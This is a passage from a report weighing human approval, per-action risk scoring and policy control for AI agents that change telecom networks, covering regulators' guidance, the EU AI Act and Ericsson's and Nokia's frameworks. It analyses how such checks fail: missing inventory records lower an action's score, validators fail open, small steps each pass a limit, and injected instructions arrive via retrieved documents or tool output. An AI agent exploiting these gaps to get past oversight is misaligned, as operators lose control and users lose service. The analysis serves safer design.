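Regulators were thinking about this before language models entered network operations. In June 2020 the consultancy Dialogic delivered *Managing AI use in telecom infrastructures* (Van der Vorst, Jelicic and colleagues, 2020) to the Dutch Radiocommunications Agency, which supervises the country's telecom networks. The study treats risk as the product of probability and effect. An AI application scores higher on probability if it learns and acts by itself and if its behaviour is hard to predict. It scores higher on effect if it can take far-reaching actions and sits at a central point in the network.

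Their most useful contribution here is a list of ways to connect an AI system to the thing it controls:

| Arrangement | Who acts, and what limits the action |
|---|---|
| Open loop | The AI system advises; a person acts and may ignore the advice |
| Human in the loop | The AI system acts; a person can stop or adjust the action |
| Rule-constrained closed loop | The AI system acts, but breaking a hard rule blocks the action or disables the system |
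| AI in the loop | The AI system acts while one or more others check its decisions |
| Closed loop | The AI system acts; people can only switch it off |

Human authorisation is closest to the first row. Van der Vorst and colleagues use "human in the loop" for oversight, where the action goes ahead unless somebody intervenes. Other writers use the phrase for prior approval, or for both, which makes much official advice hard to interpret.

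The study was cautious about people as a safeguard. Van der Vorst and colleagues found it highly questionable whether a person can always grasp the consequences of a decision and step in quickly enough. They also warned that overseers get used to a system that is usually right, until an arrangement with a person in it works like a closed loop. (How often approvers really miss errors is a matter for the later section on approvers.)

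They also saw a danger in local errors that spread. For example, one base station might wrongly strengthen its signal in some direction. A second measures that signal and adjusts its own settings to match, and the error spreads to a third. Each step looks reasonable to whoever reviews that base station alone, so approving actions one at a time would not necessarily catch the error.

For diagnosis during a major failure, they suggested a check that needs no approver. The AI system assesses the cause of the fault several times, each time without the data from one subsystem, and the operator sees whether the conclusion still holds. If removing one router's alarms changes the diagnosis, the diagnosis depends on that router. The check takes little effort, shows how much a missing or faulty reading matters, and would help an approver decide which readings to examine. It can't reveal a fault that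 none of the subsystems measures.

Van der Vorst and colleagues advised the agency to start with measures for the whole system: raising awareness, requiring transparency, helping operators to analyse risks and setting criteria for their processes. They suggested certification and audits as possible tools for particular applications, but did not recommend compulsory sign-off. Several equipment suppliers told them that AI would eventually control most network functions. Van der Vorst and colleagues doubted that this would happen entirely within five years. In the TM Forum's 2026 survey, about a fifth of respondents placed their company at Level 3 or above, which supports that doubt.

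### The 2025 guidance on industrial systems

The joint guidance of December 2025 is the most authoritative official statement in favour of keeping people involved in control decisions. CISA and ASD's ACSC wrote it with the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the cyber-security authorities of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It covers operational technology (OT), the computers that control physical processes such as power, water or manufacturing. Most of a telephone network falls outside that definition, so the guidance applies to telecom operators mainly by analogy, though the analogy is close where an AI system runs a site's power or cooling.

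The agencies' firmest statement is that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments", because it can make up plausible but false answers. They use "safety" to mean only the physical safety of people and property. A model that tunes a plant to use less energy is therefore not making a safety decision, unless the tuning affects a safety limit.

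This sentence is closer to a no-go zone than to an approval rule. It still allows a language model to make suggestions for a person to decide on, but the agencies are uneasy about that too, and they list false information given to human decision-makers among the causes of unsafe conditions and damaged equipment.

The guidance also sorts AI uses by their place in the Purdue model, a standard way of layering industrial systems from the machinery up to the office:

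| Level | What is there | AI uses that the agencies list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves, motors | Produces data for training models and spotting deviations |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state |
| 2 | Supervision of one process | Models that find early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
| 3 | Supervision of a whole site | Maintenance forecasts; recommendations to operators |
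| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents that improve workflows; analysis of plant data |

The agencies write that predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, possibly on data exported from the plant. This describes established and potential practice and does not forbid anything. The pattern is still sensible, because it lets a small model that engineers can test thoroughly act beside the machinery, where no person could react fast enough, and keeps a large, unpredictable model several layers away. To preserve that distance, the agencies want the plant to push data out to the AI system, so that the system needs no standing connection into the plant.

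The agencies advise owners to "limit active control of OT infrastructure by AI without a human in the loop", for reasons of safety and delay. The section on oversight distinguishes passive systems from active ones. A passive system only makes recommendations, which the plant can feed into its existing change-management process, where people review every other change. An active system influences the controls directly, and the agencies urge caution with these because "problems can escalate before operators become aware of them".

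Where an AI system does update control logic, they suggest involving a person when triggered by a safety threshold, a reading from an alternative sensor, or a change in the plant's state. For instance, an AI system might be allowed to adjust a pump by up to 5% on its own but need approval for larger changes. It might also have to stop and ask whenever a second pressure gauge disagrees with the first. This second rule addresses incomplete observability more directly than anything in Smith and Pai's draft, because it calls for a person when instruments disagree.

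The agencies expect owners to know the conditions in which an AI system gives wrong results, and to compare its false alarms with the base rate of real faults. For example, if one reading in 1,000 reflects a real fault, and a model catches every fault but raises a false alarm on 1% of healthy readings, about ten of every eleven alarms are false. If every alarm leads to a proposed repair, the approver will refuse most of the proposals. The agencies also warn that alarm errors distract operators and lead to further mistakes.

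In their section on failsafes, the agencies note that adding an AI system to a plant inevitably creates new ways for the plant to fail. They say owners should cover these in their existing safety and incident procedures, including how to bypass or replace the AI system, and that the system should fail without disrupting critical operations. Elsewhere they ask for mechanisms that return any AI-enabled process to conventional automation or manual control, and for performance thresholds below which this happens.

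The agencies warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills they need to take over when it fails, and they list keeping people trained as one benefit of involving them in decisions. This is perhaps the best practical reason for human approval that doesn't depend on catching errors, because an engineer who regularly reviews routing changes is better prepared to make one by hand.

All of this advice is voluntary, according to the document's disclaimer, and the NSA (2025) encourages owners to follow its main points, including keeping a human in the loop for critical decisions. The agencies don't list the actions that need approval or say how long an approver should have to decide. They also report no trial in which approval prevented accidents.

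### Which infrastructure AI the EU regulates

The European Union's AI Act is binding, but it classifies whole systems as high-risk, based on the provider's intended purpose, while supporters of human approval classify individual actions. Under Annex III, point 2, an AI system is high-risk if it is intended to be a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, of road traffic, or of the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

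The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret this narrowly. A safety component must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure against risks that would otherwise injure people or damage property. It may do so by detecting danger, finding worn parts, preventing or limiting harm, or supervising another safety system. Software that serves only cyber-security does not count. To be high-risk, the system must also be used by a "critical entity", a company that a member state has formally identified as essential. Providers of public communications networks are eligible, but the designation can be confidential, so a supplier may not know whether its customer has it. The Commission suggests that customers demand compliance in the contract.

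Adding a human approver does not change whether an AI system is classed as high-risk because, as the Commission explains, human involvement cannot alter the system's purpose. The Act exempts narrow procedural and preparatory tasks, but the Commission does not consider a system preparatory if it produces a specific recommendation on a case. In electricity, the draft classes an AI system as high-risk if it detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about load distribution or shutdown, even though a person makes those decisions.

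### Is a radio optimisation program a safety component?

The Commission's examples indicate that an energy-saving controller that puts cells to sleep clearly falls outside the category. For digital infrastructure, the draft excludes systems that optimise the network and those that predict its load. Its example of a system inside the category is a fire-alarm controller in a cloud computing centre, whereas putting a cell to sleep does not protect anything from fire or collapse.

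The amended AI Act seems to support this only in part. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that revises the Act, says that systems do not qualify as safety components if their only use is in "non-safety related aspects" of performance optimisation, efficiency or automation. But an AI system still qualifies if its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety.

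Suppose the controller puts to sleep the only cell in a mountain valley, and an injured walker cannot call for help. A lawyer could argue that this malfunction endangered a person's health. The Commission already counts an AI system that controls traffic lights as high-risk, partly because a malfunction could obstruct emergency services. It would be odd to cover software that might delay an ambulance but not software that might prevent anyone from calling one. Recital 55, in the Act's explanatory preamble, also supports the argument. The text that the Dresden firm DATUREX reproduces describes safety components as protecting either the physical integrity of infrastructure or "the health and safety of persons and property", which is broader than the Commission's test.

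One good reply is that the Act concerns risks from the failure of a component, whereas a lost call in the valley does harm only if there is an accident at that moment, out of range of every other network. Another is that the Commission tells assessors to consider whether a backup could prevent the harm, and in a city the neighbouring cells usually would. A controller that works only where cells overlap is therefore very probably outside the category. But a controller that can remove the last coverage from an area, or take capacity from a network slice reserved for emergency calls, is much harder to classify as mere optimisation.

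Nobody can settle the point yet. The European Commission published its draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, seven weeks before Parliament and Council signed the amendments, and according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) it has promised a final version by the end of the year. The final version will not be binding, and the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) acknowledge that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

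The Act has another route to high-risk status, through product law, which covers radio equipment among other products. The amendments narrow this route for telecoms. A product no longer qualifies if it needs an outside assessment solely because of risks to the radio spectrum, or interference that does not affect health and safety.

### What Article 14 asks of people

Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to make human oversight possible. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing the system must be able to interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output in any situation, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

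The list does not include prior approval of each action. An operator could let a high-risk system make thousands of changes a night and still comply, provided that competent people could watch it, undo what it did and stop it. *Article 14* adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. The user may take no action on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. There is no such rule for infrastructure. In the terms of this report, the Act requires human oversight of high-risk infrastructure systems but lets the operator decide whether to require human authorisation.

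The stop button is hard to provide because halting a controller can leave the network in an unsafe state. If somebody halts the energy-saving controller at four in the morning, sleeping cells may stay asleep through the rush hour because the software that would have woken them is no longer running. To halt in a safe state, the controller would have to wake the cells first. If somebody halts a controller while it is moving traffic between links, operators may not know whether the old or the new configuration is safe without telemetry from both.

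### When the duties begin

The duties for high-risk systems under Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amendments, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). High-risk systems under product law have until 2 August 2028. Parliament and Council said they delayed the duties because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

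McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) explains that a system already in use before 2 December 2027 is exempt from the duties unless its design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Under the amending regulation, the exemption also covers units sold after the deadline, provided the supplier lawfully sold at least one unit of the same type and model before it and the design stays the same.

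That rule suits a fire-alarm controller, which may not change for fifteen years, but it fits less well with an AI system whose supplier replaces the underlying model every few months. If a new model counts as a significant change, most such systems will soon lose the exemption. The rule also gives operators a reason to keep an old model in service after a more reliable one is available.

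## The case for scoring each action by risk

The AI Act classifies whole systems, and Smith and Pai label types of action in advance. But the same type of action can be trivial in one place and dangerous in another. If a controller wrongly puts a city-centre cell to sleep while five others cover the same streets, almost nobody notices. If it does the same to the only cell in a mountain valley, an injured walker may be unable to call for help. Supporters of risk scoring want software to rate each action when an AI system proposes it, and to apply stricter checks as the stakes rise. Routine actions would then go ahead without human review, and a person would see only the few with the highest stakes.

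The case for scoring each action by risk is economic. Suppose a check costs 1 unit and catches a mistake in one of every 200 actions. The check is worthwhile only where the mistake would cost more than 200 units. An operator that checks every action equally spends most of its effort on actions that could not do that much harm.

### Ericsson's six dimensions

The most detailed scheme for telephone networks is in *Criticality-Based Guard Rail Validation for AI Agent Decisions in Autonomous Telecom Networks* (Sharma, 2026), by an Ericsson engineer. When a model produces an output such as "reduce transmit power on this cell by 3 dB", management software turns it into a command, which then runs on the live network. Sharma points out that no current standard requires a check on the individual output before it runs. The proposed framework would intercept every output that changes the network, score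 it on six dimensions, and choose a check based on the scores.

| Dimension | Scores | Weight | Most it can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | 1 one element; 2 several; 3 a network slice; 4 the whole network | 1 | 4 |
| Type of action | 0 read; 1 configure; 2 activate; 3 deactivate; 4 shut down | 1 | 4 |
| Service affected | 1 sensors and other machines; 2 mobile broadband; 3 services that need very short delays; 4 emergency | 1.5 | 6 |
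| Agent's autonomy | 0 advisory; 1 supervised; 2 autonomous | 1 | 2 |
| Reversibility | 0 immediate; 1 delayed; 2 irreversible | 1 | 2 |
| Recent pattern | 0 normal; 1 frequent; 2 oscillating or burst | 1.5 | 3 |

The total is *S* = *d*<sub>1</sub> + *d*<sub>2</sub> + 1.5*d*<sub>3</sub> + *d*<sub>4</sub> + *d*<sub>5</sub> + 1.5*d*<sub>6</sub>, with a maximum of 21. If a cell carries several services, the score uses the most critical one. An agent can't lower an action's score by describing a shutdown as a reading, because the software looks up the type of action in the network's data model.

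The last dimension is meant to catch actions that look harmless individually. An action scores 1 if the agent keeps changing the same setting on the same equipment. It scores 2 if it reverses a recent change or occurs while several agents are changing the same equipment. Operators can exempt planned work, such as load balancing that involves many agents.

### Four levels of checking

| Score | Level | Check before the action runs |
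|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Low | None; the software logs the action |
| 5 to 8 | Medium | Comparison with bounds that the operator has set |
| 9 to 12 | High | Agreement from one independent validator |
| 13 and above | Critical | Agreement from two of three validators by default, or from all of them if the action affects emergency services |

Because two weights are 1.5, totals can fall between the bands. The software assigns a level only when the total reaches that level's lower limit, so 12.5 is still High. Actions that only read data are always Low.

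Bounds at the Medium level might keep transmit power between 0 and 46 dBm, limit handover policy changes to five a minute, or require a minimum number of cells in an area. A validator is a separate program that evaluates another agent's output. It can be a second model, a set of rules or a lookup of the network's state, but it must differ from other validators in design, training data or method. It returns "agree", "disagree" or "uncertain". If a single validator is uncertain or too slow, the operator's policy determines whether the software delays the action, reduces its scope or passes it to a person.

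People do not normally approve actions at any of the four levels, but they hear about an action when the software blocks or escalates it. Sharma counts automatic blocking towards meeting the override requirement in Article 14 of the AI Act, although that article gives the power to override to people.

The default weights and thresholds are stricter than Sharma's statement that routine energy-saving actions would proceed unimpeded. If an autonomous agent puts an ordinary broadband cell to sleep, the score is 1 + 3 + 1.5 × 2 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 10, so a validator has to agree every time. Even the mildest change such an agent can make, an instantly reversible setting on one cell that serves only sensors, scores 5.5 and needs a bounds check. Operators can change the weights and thresholds, and Sharma advises them to run the framework in a logging-only mode before it blocks anything.

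### Why the fast controller gets only a bounds check

The near-real-time RIC may have as little as ten milliseconds to measure, decide and act. Sharma judges that too short for calls to outside validators, so this controller only checks each action against locally stored limits and a list of permitted actions. It sends any action that exceeds the limits or matches nothing on the list to the slower controller for the full procedure. It looks for suspicious patterns only after acting, so that check can alert an operator but can't prevent the damage. Sharma acknowledges that this version is less safe than the full one.

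*xTRUCE* (Xia, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a different safeguard, and its results indicate how much a check on limits can miss. The researchers had four radio applications make conflicting demands and corrupted those demands by varying amounts. One comparison scheme only cut each action back to the equipment's physical limits. In simulation it never broke a physical limit, but in 65 to 92% of decision rounds it left at least one protected user below a guaranteed 2 megabits per second. Sharma's bounds can include service guarantees, so this result counts only against a list of bounds that omits them.

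Xia and colleagues also show that a fast controller can calculate actions as well as check bounds. Their software finds an action that respects both the physical limits and the guarantees, then divides any shortfall according to the operator's priorities. On a test network with one real cell and four phones, the calculation took a median of 13.3 milliseconds. It met its 100-millisecond deadline in 89.3% of rounds, and in the rest the controller used a different action that had passed the safety checks. The calculation would be too slow for the shortest control loops. It also assumes that the controller knows the state of the radio network, so it doesn't address incomplete observability.

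### An idle cell that carries emergency calls

Sharma's main example is an energy-saving application that finds a cell with no traffic and proposes to switch it off. The cell happens to be the only one in its area that provides the emergency slice. The action affects one element (1), deactivates it (3), touches an emergency service (4, weighted 1.5), comes from an autonomous agent (2), takes some time to reverse (1) and follows no unusual pattern (0):

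1 + 3 + 1.5 × 4 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 13

This is just inside the Critical band, and all three validators must approve the action because the cell carries an emergency service. The first, a set of rules, approves it because the cell has no load. The second, a trained model, rejects it because no other cell provides emergency coverage there. The third, which checks constraints, rejects it because the area would fall below its guaranteed coverage. The software blocks the action and notifies the operator.

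The total is only just high enough to require more than one validator. If the operator had classed the agent as supervised, the total would be 12 and one validator would be enough. Lowering the weight on the service from 1.5 to 1.4 would give 12.6, with the same result. Sharma lists this sensitivity among the framework's limitations.

### When the inventory omits the emergency service

The example works because the operator's inventory records that the cell carries emergency calls. The next calculation is not in Sharma's paper. Suppose the record is missing, and the software falls back on 2, the value for mobile broadband, which Sharma prescribes as the default for networks without slices:

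1 + 3 + 1.5 × 2 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 10

The cell and the danger are the same, but the action now needs one validator instead of three. If the operator uses the rule-based validator, which detected only an idle cell, the action goes ahead. The other two might also miss the danger if they read the same inventory. Automatic checkers for coding agents have a similar weakness. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that three such checkers approved 54 to 93% of out-of-scope actions, mostly where nobody had stated the rule that the action broke.

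Missing information therefore reduces scrutiny, although it should increase it. The score falls further if the data model has no record of the target, because the software then treats the action as a configuration change, which scores 1 instead of 3. With both records missing, the total is 8, and a bounds check replaces the validators.

In a network without slices, the broadband value applies to every cell by design, so the only cell in a valley would score 10 even if every record were complete.

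The recent-pattern dimension may have the same flaw. The software keeps its history in memory, so a restart would presumably clear it, and an agent that had been reversing its own changes all evening would look normal again. Smith and Pai avoid this by counting from a stored audit trail. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) describes a gate for AI agents in general that similarly sets its counters to zero when it cannot read them, unless the operator has configured the agent's role to fail closed. The gate does log the affected rules as "not evaluated", though, so an auditor can find the gap afterwards.

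None of the six dimensions measures how good the telemetry is. A proposal based on a fifteen-minute-old reading gets the same score as one based on a current reading, and a broken cell that reports zero phones gets the same score as an empty one.

### Checks that give way

Several of Sharma's rules fail open. If nobody has defined bounds for a setting, the software counts the bounds check as passed and adds a note to the log. If too few sufficiently different validators exist for a High action, the software uses a bounds check instead. If too few validators answer in time for a Critical action, one validator's judgement is enough. The software blocks the action and escalates it only if none answers.

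Even with its correct score of 13, the emergency cell can be switched off under the fallback rule. If the second and third validators are offline, perhaps because of the same fault that emptied the cell, the first still approves the shutdown because the load is zero, and the shutdown goes ahead. For a High action, the rules can remove every check. If too few validators are available and no bounds are defined, an action that scores 12 goes ahead with only a log entry.

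Another clause seems to rule this out, because it requires the software to escalate any High or Critical action that lacks validator consensus when no validators are available. The two sets of rules are hard to reconcile for a High action, since one sends it to a person and the other to a bounds check. Sharma lists as a limitation that the framework falls back to lower levels when validators are absent, which supports the weaker reading, the bounds check. An engineer who built the framework from the paper would have to choose between the two, and that choice would determine whether the framework fails open or closed when the network is in trouble.

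The fast controller is stricter here than the slow one because it escalates any action missing from its list. But the slow controller might then score the action Medium, find no bounds for it and allow it.

Fail-open rules let automation keep working when bounds are missing or a check fails. A framework that blocked every setting without defined bounds would halt most automation on its first day, before engineers had written bounds for thousands of settings. It would also stop an agent from restoring service whenever a validator crashed. Shaw measured the overhead of a stricter rule, under which the gate gives no decision until it has safely stored a record of it. Writing the record took about 45% of the server's time per decision at low load. On a laptop, one customer's agents could get a median of 58.5 decisions a second with acceptable delays. That would be ample for an rApp that proposes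 a few changes an hour, but not for thousands of cells that each need a decision every second.

### Scoring the unknown at its worst

Giving a missing value its highest possible score would restore the unrecorded emergency cell's score to 13, but it would also give a score of 13 to every ordinary cell with an incomplete record.

Suppose there are 1,000 requests each night to put a cell to sleep, 50 of them for cells that lack a service record, and nearly all of these 50 are ordinary. Suppose also that each validator wrongly rejects 5% of harmless actions. With the default value of 2, a single validator would needlessly keep two or three of the 50 cells awake. With the worst value, three independent validators must all agree, so they would wrongly block 1 − 0.95<sup>3</sup>, or about 14%, which is seven cells. An operator could tolerate seven false alarms a night. If half of all the records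 were missing, there would be about 70 false alarms, and engineers would soon stop reading them.

A more selective method is to calculate the lowest and highest possible totals, and to look for the missing record only if they fall in different bands. But an unknown service can move the total by 4.5 points, and the Medium and High bands are only 4 points wide. The missing record therefore always leaves the band in doubt, unless the other dimensions already put the action in the top one. For the sleeping cell, the possible totals run from 8.5 to 13, which covers three bands. Operators would have to repair the inventory first, which would probably improve safety more than adjusting the weights.

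A gate can also block an action until the record exists. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested such a gate on simulated network operations. The gate allowed a configuration change only if trusted records confirmed the approval, the device, the exact change and the maintenance window. It allowed all 30 approved changes and blocked all 90 variants in which a record was missing or did not match, whereas a blanket ban on configuration changes blocked all 30 approved changes. However, the approved changes all had complete records, so the test does not show how many legitimate changes the gate would block in a network with incomplete records.

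*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) similarly bars an action from running immediately if its risk is too high, the software's confidence is too low, or nobody can set bounds for it. The action can still wait as a draft for confirmation. Sharma's framework would let the same unbounded action pass if its score was Medium.

Another repair is to handle the worst cases with fixed rules instead of scores. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that a risk score must not replace fixed checks on non-negotiable constraints, and should only decide whether a permitted action needs extra approval or logging. Sharma suggests that a validator should never allow the last cell serving an emergency slice to be deactivated, but that rule needs the missing record of which cells serve the slice. A rule against switching off the last cell in an area needs only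 a coverage map, and would have protected the emergency cell whatever its score.

### What a single total hides

Even with perfect records, a weighted sum lets a low value on one dimension offset a high value on another. Suppose an autonomous agent makes an irreversible change to a setting across the whole broadband network. The change scores 4 + 1 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 0 = 12, so one validator can approve it, although it affects far more people than a change to one idle cell. Smith and Pai would keep some changes of this kind, such as those to routing policy, out of the agent's fixed registry.

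Dai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems*, assessed each kind of risk separately. Their software estimated how far the effects of each possible repair could spread, how hard the repair would be to undo, and how uncertain its outcome was. It ruled out any repair that exceeded the threshold for even one of these. They tested it on a practice ticket-booking service made of 41 small programs, into which they injected 11 kinds of fault. In one incident, restarting the payment service was the best match for the fault, but the software rejected the restart because it scored 0.59 for irreversibility, above the threshold of 0.55. The software gradually closed off connections instead, which resolved the incident in 52 seconds.

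The rate of false repairs, meaning those that failed or made things worse, was 11.2% with separate thresholds and 15.2% when Dai and colleagues merged the three measures into one score. Part of that gap is probably because the version with separate thresholds passed 36.5% of decisions to people, while the merged version passed only 15.2%. In a fairer comparison, where each method escalated about 34% of decisions, the false repair rate was 11.4% with separate thresholds and 14.5% with a single overall cost. Those two methods also differed in other ways, so the result favours separate thresholds but is not conclusive.

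Their measure of uncertainty also responds to missing knowledge in the right direction. It is the disagreement among five prediction models, which grows when a fault is unlike anything in their training data. The change-risk formula that Bilal and colleagues propose has the same tendency:

Risk = *α* × blast radius + *β* × novelty + *γ* × (1 − coverage)

Blast radius is the potential impact, novelty is the distance from changes known to be safe, and coverage is the extent to which tests exercise whatever the change touches. An untested change therefore scores higher than a tested one. An operator could add a similar term for the share of telemetry that is missing or out of date. A change must still comply with policy and pass verification, however low its risk score.

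### Actions that are safe only separately

Once an action has passed its check, Sharma's software compares it with other pending decisions. Two decisions conflict if they change the same setting on the same equipment in opposite directions, or if they can't both happen, as when one activates a cell and the other deactivates it. The software gives priority first to the more critical service, then to urgent work such as fault recovery, then to the agent with the better record.

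This finds only direct conflicts, as Sharma acknowledges. Suppose cells A and B cover the same village, and each has permission to sleep because the other is awake. The two decisions concern different equipment, so the software finds no conflict, both cells sleep, and the village loses its signal. In *Agentic AI for Ultra-Modern Networks*, Singh, Bhat and colleagues (2025) simulated a related case, in which moving users out of a crowded cell strained its weakened neighbour.

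To catch such cases, the software has to check redundancy and other work in progress before it scores an action. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes a system at a large cloud provider that does this. The system works out which customers an action could affect, confirms that there is enough spare equipment to cover for the target, and checks whether other operations could add to the impact. It blocks any action whose blast radius exceeds a set limit and refers it to a person. All three calculations depend on an accurate map of the network, so an incomplete inventory would undermine them too.

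### How many actions reach a person

Sharma reports no empirical evaluation. The paper compares the framework with a list of known attacks and with the AI Act's requirements, but leaves measuring its speed and the distribution of its scores to later work. It is therefore unknown whether this framework would refer only a few actions to a person, though others have measured comparable schemes.

Malik, who works on Microsoft's Azure network, reports the most favourable result, from a system that sorts actions into four risk classes. It resolved more than 90% of incidents in well-understood categories without human involvement. Fewer than 5% of its repairs were unnecessary, and none of those affected customers. An agent gains authority in a category by performing well there, and loses it automatically if failures increase. But Malik does not give the number of incidents, and the 90% figure excludes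 the unusual faults whose telemetry is hardest to interpret.

In the experiment by Dai and colleagues, the software escalated more than a third of decisions to a person. Operators could reduce false repairs to 7.8% by tightening the safety limit, but this raised the share of escalated decisions to 48.2%. The software also escalated fewer decisions when engineers were busier, 27.8% at half load and only 2.8% at 80% load. Dai and colleagues present this as a way to save attention for ambiguous cases. In a major outage, however, this would send the fewest decisions to people when a wrong one could do the most harm.

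*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) simulated responses to cyber-attacks that depended on the model's confidence rather than the stakes. The software isolated a suspect machine or user if the model was at least 80% confident that the activity was malicious, closed the alert if the model judged the activity benign, and sent the rest to an analyst. Human reviews fell from 76 a day to 6, and the median time to contain an attack fell from 28.7 minutes to 8.9. But the software contained only 17 of 73 attacks, compared with 32 when people reviewed every alert. It closed some attacks as benign, so no analyst saw them. About 2 of its 16 daily interventions targeted harmless activity, and raising the threshold to 95% reduced these errors only to 1.3 a day.

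## The case for people setting policy and machines acting

A scheme that scores every action still sends some decisions to a person, and in the experiment by Dai and colleagues it sent more than a third. Supporters of policy control would take people out of these decisions too. Engineers would write down what the network should achieve and what it must never do, and machines would choose and carry out every action within those limits.

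A policy for the controller that puts cells to sleep might be to save as much power as possible, keep a usable signal everywhere that has one now, and never have more than 20% of a district's cells asleep at once. Engineers would debate these rules, test them on last month's data and approve them. The controller would then choose which cells to put to sleep without anyone approving each one. Engineers call this kind of goal an intent because it specifies the outcome and leaves the steps to the machine.

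### Pace, scale and coupling

Two technology chiefs at the equipment maker Nokia argue in *The Glass Box Imperative* that networks will have to adjust themselves continuously, without a person approving each change. Their reasons are that conditions change faster than people can work, modern networks are too complex to adjust by hand, and a change in one domain affects others.

Pace is a good reason in the fastest control loops, but a change to routing policy can often wait an hour.

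In Fierce Network's *Verizon*, an interview from June 2026, the US operator's chief technology officer, Yago Tenorio, says its network made more than 70 million automated configuration changes in 2025, or about two a second. If a person spent one minute on each and worked 1,800 hours a year, Verizon would need about 650 approvers. That is only 2% of its 33,000 technology staff, but a minute is hardly enough to read a change, and at ten minutes each it would need about 6,500. If only 1% of the changes were high-risk, spending ten minutes on each of those would take about 65 people. The volume therefore rules out human approval of every change, which hardly anyone proposes, but not of a small high-risk share.

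Nokia illustrates coupling with congestion in the transport network. When the transport network reroutes traffic, the RAN and the core may adjust to protect their own performance, which changes the traffic again and triggers another reroute (the section on checks across layers covers such loops). An approver on the transport team might find each reroute sensible. But a controller confined to the transport network would have the same limited view, so coupling is a reason to coordinate the domains but not, by itself, a reason to remove people. Nokia agrees that coupling is a reason to coordinate, and warns that separate AI loops in each domain could make the whole network unstable.

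### What approval costs an operator

*Industry perspective*, which the equipment maker Ericsson wrote with the Australian operator Telstra in 2026, makes a fuller argument against approving changes one at a time. It attributes about 80% of major outages to changes made by people. Operators respond by changing as little as possible. They set up approval boards and change reviews, which delay work and occupy skilled engineers. They also buy spare capacity to hedge against the risk of change, and keep old configurations because removing them might break something. Ericsson and Telstra call this the fragility trap.

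They add that operators restrict access to live systems, so less experienced engineers never learn how the network behaves and knowledge stays with a small group. This partly answers the claim that requiring human approval keeps people in practice, since a review board may give that practice only to its own members. But full autonomy would give everyone else even less practice.

The 80% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because people still design most changes to a network's configuration and so would cause most of the outages that result from changes even if they were very careful. A fair comparison would need the failure rate per change for people and for machines on similar work, which Ericsson and Telstra do not give.

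People would still make mistakes if they wrote only policies. Suppose an engineer's change has a 1% chance of breaking the router it applies to. A thousand separate changes will then break about ten routers, at different times. A policy with the same 1% chance of being wrong, applied to all thousand routers at once, also breaks ten on average, but it has a 99% chance of breaking none and a 1% chance of breaking them all. Policy control is safer only if people check a policy much more thoroughly than they would check a single change. They probably could, because there are far fewer policies and nobody has to write one in the middle of the night. Trying each policy on a few routers first would also help.

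### Nokia's glass box

Nokia sets conditions for letting a system act without approval. People must be able to inspect what it did, its actions must stay within explicit limits, and operators must be able to undo them. Nokia calls this a glass box and divides it into five properties, shown here with an invented example:

| Property | What it covers | Example: a cell goes to sleep |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | What the system decided, where and when | Cell 14, asleep from 02:10 |
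| Provenance | Which version of the model or policy was active | Energy policy, version 7 |
| Traceability | The signals and context behind the action | No phones connected; neighbours at 20% load |
| Safety controls | Guardrails, limits on each action, rollback | No more than 20% of the district asleep; wake command available |
| Auditability | Clear accountability for every intervention | The engineer who signed version 7 |

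"Observability" here means being able to see the AI system's decisions, whereas in control theory it concerns the state of the network. A system can have all five properties and still be wrong about the network. If cell 14 is broken, whoever investigates in the morning can see from the record that the controller received a count of zero and followed its policy, but forty people will still have been without a signal.

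Nokia recommends starting with a few narrow control loops in advisory mode, where the system only makes recommendations. The operator would let the system act, within limits, after confirming that observability, provenance and rollback work in live operation. Advisory mode is a poor test of rollback because the system makes no changes to undo. The operator would have to practise by rolling back changes that engineers made on the system's advice.

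In the finished design, agents within each domain make fast decisions under tight limits, while a governance layer across the network settles conflicts and controls permissions. Nokia rejects a single central agent as too slow and too brittle. Oğuz Sunay, one of the two technology chiefs, told Fierce Network that human judgement belongs "at the governance and approval layer, rather than at every routine decision". His wording doesn't rule out a person approving actions that aren't routine, so Nokia's position is less absolute than its case against per-event approval suggests.

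### Control before an action, intervention during it

Wu and several co-authors, in their Internet-Draft of July 2026, agree that human oversight cannot keep up with execution at machine speed. They say the volume and speed of the data usually make constant escalation to people impractical. They offer no measurements, since the draft only sets out a problem for engineers to solve. They are much less confident than Nokia that limits written in advance will hold.

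Most guardrails apply fixed limits to the text that enters or leaves a model, or to one step at a time. Wu argues that such checks cannot reliably contain an agent that works out its own path to a goal, because the path varies from one run to the next. Steps that are individually valid can also add up to a bad result. A rule might let an agent lower a cell's transmit power by up to 3 dB at a time, but four 3 dB cuts would each pass and together reduce the power to about a sixteenth of its original level. Malicious instructions can bypass a check on the user's input by arriving in a document the agent retrieves or in a tool's output.

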